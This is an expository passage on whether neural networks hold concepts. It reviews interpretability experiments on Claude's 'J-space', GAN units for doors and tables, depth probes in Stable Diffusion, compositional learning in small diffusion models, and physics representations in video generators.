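To test whether one lens vector serves many questions, the researchers swapped the strengths of two vectors and left everything else unchanged. Suppose the vector for "France" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "China" is (0, 1, 0) and the activations are (3, 0.5, 2). The swap changes the activations to (0.5, 3, 2). The third number, which stands for everything unrelated to either word, stays the same.

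They made this exchange at every token, in a band of middle layers, while Claude completed sentences about France. The exchange was the same whatever the sentence asked for. Claude's answer for the capital changed from Paris to Beijing, for the language from French to Chinese, and for the continent from Europe to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the currency became the yuan.

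Anthropic takes the result as proof that Claude doesn't keep a separate representation of the country for each type of question, since editing one should have left the other answers unchanged. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a lens vector is an average over many contexts and could overlap with several separate representations at once. But if they all responded to the same edit, they would have a part in common, which would itself be a shared representation.

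The larger experiment gave less consistent results. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 exchanges for each question. The answer that fitted the new word became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101, or 53%. The exchange worked best for countries and poorly for number words. These totals count each question separately, so they don't show how often one exchange changed all four answers together, which is closer to what Evans's constraint requires.

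Most failures came from words whose lens vectors were only weakly active to begin with. Claude may handle small numbers without using the J-space, or it may use a representation of "seven" that doesn't match the lens vector for the word. In the second case, the number could still have a single representation that the lens doesn't detect. The lens also has no single vector for an idea that takes more than one token to name, such as "prompt injection".

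These prompts contained the word "France". To test whether a concept also works when the prompt doesn't name it, the researchers used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing that representation with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, replacements succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

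The lens vector is only a small part of what the model encodes about a spider. The researchers built another representation of each unstated idea without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hinted at the idea in different ways and asked different questions about it. Only about 10% to 15% of the variation in these representations lay in the J-space. Swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping all the rest changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the rest from restoring the idea to the J-space.

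This looks a little like the distinction between a concept and a conception, with a small representation that can be used in many thoughts and a much larger body of information behind it. The comparison is speculative, because the experiment doesn't show what the remaining 85% to 90% contains.

### Speaking Spanish and knowing that it is Spanish

The lens also detects representations shared between languages. When the researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing them with the English words "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This agrees with Lindsey's finding that English has a special role in Claude.

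Other tasks don't use the shared representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read the question. In one example, the results were these:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
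| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence added switches language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. Claude must have some other state, unaffected by the exchange, that keeps it writing in Spanish. This need not violate the Generality Constraint, which applies to thoughts, not skills. A child can speak Spanish before knowing that it is one language among many. Detecting the French sentence looks more like a thought about the language, but it may require only noticing a change, which a listener can do without knowing either language.

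The researchers found a similar split with line lengths. When Claude continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, no character count appeared in the J-space, and altering the J-space didn't move the line breaks. When they asked Claude how long a line was, the count appeared there, and altering it changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same alteration changed the answer from F to S. Information that one process uses can therefore become available to others when a question requires it.

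### What works when the J-space is blocked

To see what the J-space is needed for, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token in a band of layers and tested Claude on 14 tasks. They kept the vectors for words Claude was about to output, since removing those would have directly damaged its answers.

Even the heaviest version of this intervention had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, classifying the sentiment of a text, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding an answer in a passage or choosing the odd one out. The largest drop was on questions with an unstated step, where accuracy was close to zero. On analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, Claude performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic problems dropped much less when Claude could write out its steps, probably because the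 text then contained the intermediate results.

Whether recall of simple facts survives depends on the question format. Anthropic lists it among the abilities that survive, but scores also fell below Haiku's on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Choosing a fact from a list seems to require less of the J-space than retrieving it.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic" and the others "flexible". They suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass it. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it, so the distinction describes their results better than it explains them.

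Psychologists use the odd-one-out task to map people's concepts, and language models do fairly well on it. But Claude could do it with the J-space blocked, so a good score on this behavioural test is weak evidence that a model has the flexible representations that Evans's constraint requires.

### How much like symbols?

In a knowledge base, every rule that mentions France uses the same symbol, and that symbol is either in a statement or not. Representations in the J-space are somewhat all-or-nothing too. Gurnee's team replaced the name of a country in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …" with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled close to the activations for one country or the other.

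The study was inspired by the theory that the brain makes a few representations available to many specialised systems at once. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, discuss the study with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They note that lens readings are "spiky", with a few words scoring far above the rest, as one would expect of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. They also point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own, since its directions run through the same units that carry everything else.

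Anthropic invited the commentary, and the theory's developers have an interest in seeing it confirmed. But the collection includes a contribution by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

In other respects, the J-space is unlike a list of symbols. After Claude had read the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed many animal names, including some that had not yet appeared. Claude seemed to represent the category through many of its members, which is closer to the theory that people categorise with remembered examples than to a node labelled "animal". Dehaene and colleagues similarly suggest that the 25 or so active vectors may be aspects of a much smaller number of ideas.

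The lens also treats the J-space as an unordered collection. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has the legs, or that there are eight of them. Evans's constraint is about whole thoughts, so to meet it a model would also need to bind these ideas together. The tags that link people to countries in LLaMA might do something similar, but nobody has shown that they work together with the J-space.

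### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that such findings justify talk of understanding, which they take to consist in grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different presentations of one thing. A model has it when a single feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in many languages and in pictures.
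- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features to one another as the facts do, for example by linking Michael Jordan to basketball. It can also follow changes, as Othello-GPT does when a move flips discs.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. Their main example is the small network that learned to add by rotation.

One objection is that a detector with many triggers is still only a detector. Beckmann and Queloz cite a feature that responds to the word "eye" in several languages, the colon in a typed smiley face and code that draws an eye. But a fire alarm might respond to smoke, heat and carbon monoxide, and we wouldn't say it has a concept of fire.

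Beckmann and Queloz also require the model to use the feature, as Claude did when it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This requirement isn't enough to answer the objection, because the alarm also has an effect when it rings. But ringing is all the alarm does, whereas a concept of fire would help whoever has it put out a fire, light one or explain how one started.

Making the same swap of China for France in the J-space had a different and appropriate effect for each question. The alarm lacks this flexibility. The representations that Gurnee's team built from varied hints and questions come even closer to concepts, because they combine many presentations of an idea with many uses of it. For ideas like these, Beckmann and Queloz's first tier seems to be a good part of having a concept. The case is much weaker for number words, where most swaps failed.

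### Several mechanisms at once

Another difficulty is that Beckmann and Queloz themselves describe a language model as a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms, some general and some very crude. For instance, when Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is about 92 and another computes that the last digit is 5, which together give 95. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball.

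These examples are fairly harmless, since each mechanism supplies part of the answer. Cases are harder when a shortcut sometimes overrides a general method, as when a model rejects a valid syllogism because the conclusion conflicts with facts the model has learned. A correct answer then gives little indication of which mechanism produced it.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues partly separated general methods from memorised material. They looked for weights that matter for many inputs and weights that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text. This fits the idea that the two coexist in one model and depend on partly different weights.

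People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and override them, and look for simpler principles that explain more, while models seem to have little central control of this kind. They conclude that mixing shortcuts with mechanisms that provide understanding makes models less trustworthy, but not that it removes the understanding. The same seems true of concepts, since Claude uses a route from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas" even though it also has a direct one. But because of such shortcuts, we can't assume that a model uses a concept in every task it answers correctly.

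The top tier is the least convincing. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish a "crystallised" rule, fixed in training like the small network's method for addition, from the "fluid" ability to find a new rule on the spot. They report that language models typically do poorly at finding new rules in the ARC-AGI puzzles, though newer models have largely overcome this weakness on the first version of the test.

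The small network has a more basic problem. Researchers trained it only to add numbers on a 113-hour clock. It can add 55 and 71 by a method that works in every case, but it can't tell which is larger, count 55 objects or recognise the word "fifty-five". It therefore reaches the highest tier even though, by Evans's standard, it has no concept of any number.

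## Evidence from image and video generators

An image generator has to place every object it draws, whereas a language model can write that three penguins are standing on a ledge without specifying where each one is. A viewer can therefore check the picture for number, support and depth by counting the penguins, seeing whether the ledge holds them up, and comparing the sizes of the near and distant ones. Because a generator could also produce a good picture by combining parts of memorized photographs, researchers look for representations of these properties inside the network as well.

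### Doors in walls but not in the sky

An older kind of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN), learns by competition. One network produces images while a second tries to tell them from photographs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs that produce pictures of churches, kitchens, living rooms and other scenes. Each unit in a layer has a small map of where in the picture it is active. The researchers compared these maps with the output of a separate program that labels objects, and scored each match by

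overlap = (area that both mark) / (area that either marks)

If a unit and the program each mark 50 pixels as a table and agree on 25 of them, the score is 25/75, or about 0.33. One unit in the dining-room network scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in its layer, that matched tables or parts of tables.

When Bau's team switched off sets of 20 units in an image generator, most of the people, curtains or windows disappeared from its pictures of conference rooms, depending on the set. The same method only shrank tables and chairs, and windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau's team suggests that the network has learned which objects are essential to a scene. Another possibility is that it uses more than 20 units to represent chairs.

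Bau and colleagues also turned up 20 door units at one point in a church scene. This produced a door if the point was on a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. The new door's size, angle and style suited the wall. The same units produced nothing in the sky or on a tree because later layers suppressed them, though the researchers couldn't explain how.

A knowledge base might state that doors are parts of buildings. The GAN's later layers enforce something similar, although the network contains no such statement. The door units meet the use condition, but they fall far short of a concept of a door because the network can use them only to draw doors.

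### Depth before the picture is visible

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether Stable Diffusion represents depth. Stable Diffusion is an open diffusion model that learned from flat images without any depth measurements. They had it generate pictures in 15 denoising steps, and at every step they trained linear probes to predict from its activations which pixels belong to the main object and how far away each part of the scene is. Generated scenes have no true depths to check against, so other programs estimated the labels from the finished pictures.

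The score for the main object is twice the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is perfect. The depth score is an error, so lower is better.

| What the probe reads | Object, step 5 | Object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| The network that converts its result to pixels | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
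| A denoising network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

By step 5 the probes had nearly reached their peak accuracy, although the picture still looked like noise to a person. In one example, a hotel room, the probe could already detect the layout, while the depth-estimation program could not detect it in the picture until step 11.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers altered the activations during the first five steps so that the probe read the main object in a different place. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. The median score for overlap between the object and its intended position rose from 0.46 in the original pictures to 0.69 in the new ones. Shifting the depth map cut the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

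In a few more examples, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and gradually moved it further back. The object in the generated picture became blurrier or smaller. The shrinking proves little, because the researchers had also shrunk the object in the depth map to match perspective. But they hadn't added any blur, so the model must have produced it.

Stable Diffusion therefore has a representation of depth that meets the information and use conditions. This representation could guide what the system does without being available for anything resembling thought, like the categories that English speakers have for the sounds *r* and *l*.

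### Inventories of visual features

Some teams have trained sparse autoencoders on image generators to extract features. What a feature represents depends partly on which part of the model it comes from. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) took features from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors, and amplified them to see whether the image changed to match. Even when this works, the feature is part of how the model represents the prompt and may not exist in the network that generates the image.

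Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, studied the network that draws the image. Their program collects the image patches that activate each feature most strongly, then finds the features whose patches best fit a written description, so nobody has to label every feature. They warn that a feature people can interpret may still be useless for controlling the picture. A better way of choosing features made the targeted region fit the description more closely, but it didn't consistently disturb the rest of the picture less. They also tried several strengths in each case and chose the best, which makes the results look better than they would with a strength fixed in advance.

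Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to erase chosen concepts from generators. According to *EraseSAE* (2026), an earlier system called SAeUron did this for an image generator by altering its dictionary features. *EraseSAE* extends the approach to video generators, which it says nobody had studied with sparse autoencoders before. Successful erasure shows that the model was using those features to generate the concept, but not that they cover everything the model encodes about it.

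### Learning to combine shape, colour and size

A concept should also combine with other concepts, and failures to combine them are easy to see in pictures. When prompted to draw pandas in unusual colours, Stable Diffusion 2.1 often coloured the background or lighting instead. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on simple shapes to find out why some combinations are harder than others.

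Each picture had a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small. The training pictures showed large red circles and three variations that each changed one property: large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. The other four combinations never appeared. The researchers specified each picture with three numbers, one for each property, instead of a written description, so mistakes couldn't come from misinterpreted text.

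The model first learned the combinations it had seen. After about 20 passes through the data, it could draw new combinations one change away from a training example, such as small blue circles. Small blue triangles, two changes away, appeared suddenly after about 40 passes.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. A picture is right only if every property is right, so they scored it by

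*P*(all) = *P*(shape) × *P*(colour) × *P*(size)

| Accuracy on each property | Accuracy on all three together |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 |

Raising the accuracy for each of the three properties from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about 0.22 to the joint score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 0.39. A single weak property can also keep the joint score low. The model learned shape and size early but colour slowly, because three of its four training combinations were red. If it gets shape and size right every time but colour only one time in ten, its joint score is 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

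Some of the suddenness therefore comes from how the researchers score the output. But the scoring is fair, since a small red triangle is wrong when a small blue one was requested.

They also worked out how long combinations should take. Suppose that the model has a chance *p* of mastering each concept at each step, independently, and never forgets one. The chance that it has mastered *n* concepts after *t* steps is

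*P*(*n*) = (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model has an independent chance *p* of 0.1 of mastering each concept at each training step, it needs 22 steps for a 90% chance of having mastered one concept, 32 steps for all of three concepts and 44 for all of ten. Ten concepts with two values each give 1,024 combinations, so a model that represented its concepts separately would gain many abilities with little extra training.

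The separation can fail. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training pictures were blue triangles. The model then drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles, so it had learned something closer to "small triangle" than to "small". Further training on the missing combinations didn't fix this. When the researchers added small circles, the model learned them at the expense of what it already knew. In a knowledge base, by contrast, an engineer could enter "small" once and apply it to any shape.

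### Combinations that a prompt doesn't bring out

A model may also be able to draw a combination before prompting can make it do so. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them periodically during training on small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five models succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, but others never did.

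The researchers then tried two stronger methods. One added a component for "blue" to the model's internal activations. The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both worked in all five models from about 6,000 steps.

The same methods had failed earlier in training, so they could not have produced the blue on their own. Something in the models must have changed at around 6,000 steps. The researchers also put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions of the same model. Ordinary prompts then worked from about the same point in training as the stronger methods. This suggests that the model learns to vary colour and size separately before it learns to connect the prompt to that ability. It is a clear case of competence without performance, though in a very simple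 world.

The result partly carried over to photographs of celebrities. Because its training data included no pictures of women in hats, a model still couldn't generate them from a prompt after two million training steps, but altering its activations made it do so.

Incomplete captions can make the problem worse. People rarely write "red strawberry", since most strawberries are red, and Park and colleagues found that a leading image generator drew a red strawberry when given the prompt "yellow strawberry". They reproduced this error by hiding the word "red" in some captions for red triangles. As they hid it more often, the model responded to requests for a blue triangle with purple triangles and finally red ones. The strawberry and panda examples are weak evidence about current image generators, but the experiments show how such failures can arise when models learn from captions that omit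 the obvious. Cyc's builders also found that writers leave out what readers already know.

### Balls that won't stay slow

Videos add the question of whether things move as they should. A program that applies the law of inertia needs only one rule for a ball that nothing is pushing, which is to add its velocity to its position at every step:

*x* → *x* + *v*

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video diffusion models on simulations of moving, colliding and falling balls to see whether the models would learn the laws of motion, which hold at any speed. Predictions were almost perfect within the range of speeds in the training videos but failed outside it, and larger models trained on more videos did no better there.

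The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, reports that a video model trained only on fast balls made slow ones speed up. When the training videos included balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square within a few frames.

Kang's team concludes that the models imitate the most similar training example. Similarity depends most on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape, even though colour makes no difference to how a ball moves. This is a cruder failure than that of the orbit-predicting network, which did not use Newton's law but still predicted new orbits well.

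The models were better at interpolation. They could predict collisions at combinations of speeds absent from the training data, provided that the training examples surrounded those combinations on all sides. They also learned to combine events. A model trained on examples of a square sliding past a stationary ball, and of a ball bouncing off a wall beside a stationary square, could show both moving at once.

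Training on more varied data helped most. In a harder test, each scene combined a red ball with four of eight other kinds of object, for 70 possible sets. People judged 67% of the model's videos of unfamiliar sets abnormal when it had trained on 6 sets, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. Variety in the data seems to matter more than the amount, as with the taxi routes and Othello games.

### What current video models encode

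Commercial video generators learn from far richer material, and their best results are impressive. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) cites a video by Google's Veo 3 in which a basketball bounces downstairs, obeying gravity, conserving momentum and deforming realistically when it lands. But a convincing video can have more than one explanation. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall because the model has learned how apples move or because the prompt mentioned it falling.

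Tests also keep finding physical mistakes. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks for several that were common at the time, including objects that float, pass through one another or move without being pushed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still concludes that video models capture regularities, such as objects usually falling, without enforcing physical laws.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, reviewed recent benchmarks and found the same pattern: the videos look plausible but fail closer inspection. They then looked inside three open models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated videos of rolling, colliding and flying balls, added noise, and ran each model on them with an empty prompt, so the models got no information from text.

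Linear probes could read speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity from the activations. No single frame reveals the strength of gravity. A probe could explain only 7% to 12% of its variation from the model's input for one moment, even without noise, but 41% to 81% from the activations for the same moment. The models must therefore have combined information from several moments. This information was mostly around the ball, where 1% to 2% of the tokens gave better readings than all the tokens together.

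The probes might have learned only how the original scenes looked, so the researchers changed the floor, the camera angle and the number of balls, and replaced a ball with a soda can. After the researchers rescaled the readings using ten videos of each new scene, the probes for Wan and CogVideoX still accounted for about 90% of the variation. The probes for Open-Sora accounted for only about 30%, although they had done well on the original scenes.

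The evidence that the models use this information is narrower. In all three models, pushing the activations towards "rolling right" often made balls roll right that would have rolled left. This worked better than prompting for it, which changed the direction 30% of the time in Wan and less than 5% in the other two. But the researchers couldn't steer speed or gravity this way, so for those quantities the models have so far met only the information condition.

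Kneifl and colleagues caution that reading a quantity from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model understands physics. Their probes also read activations from simulated videos with correct physics. The next step would be to probe a model while it is generating a mistake, as researchers have done with wrong verbs, to find out whether it has misrepresented the ball's speed. Even then, the probes would test only whether the model encodes the ball's speed at each moment, not whether it keeps that speed constant when nothing acts on the ball.
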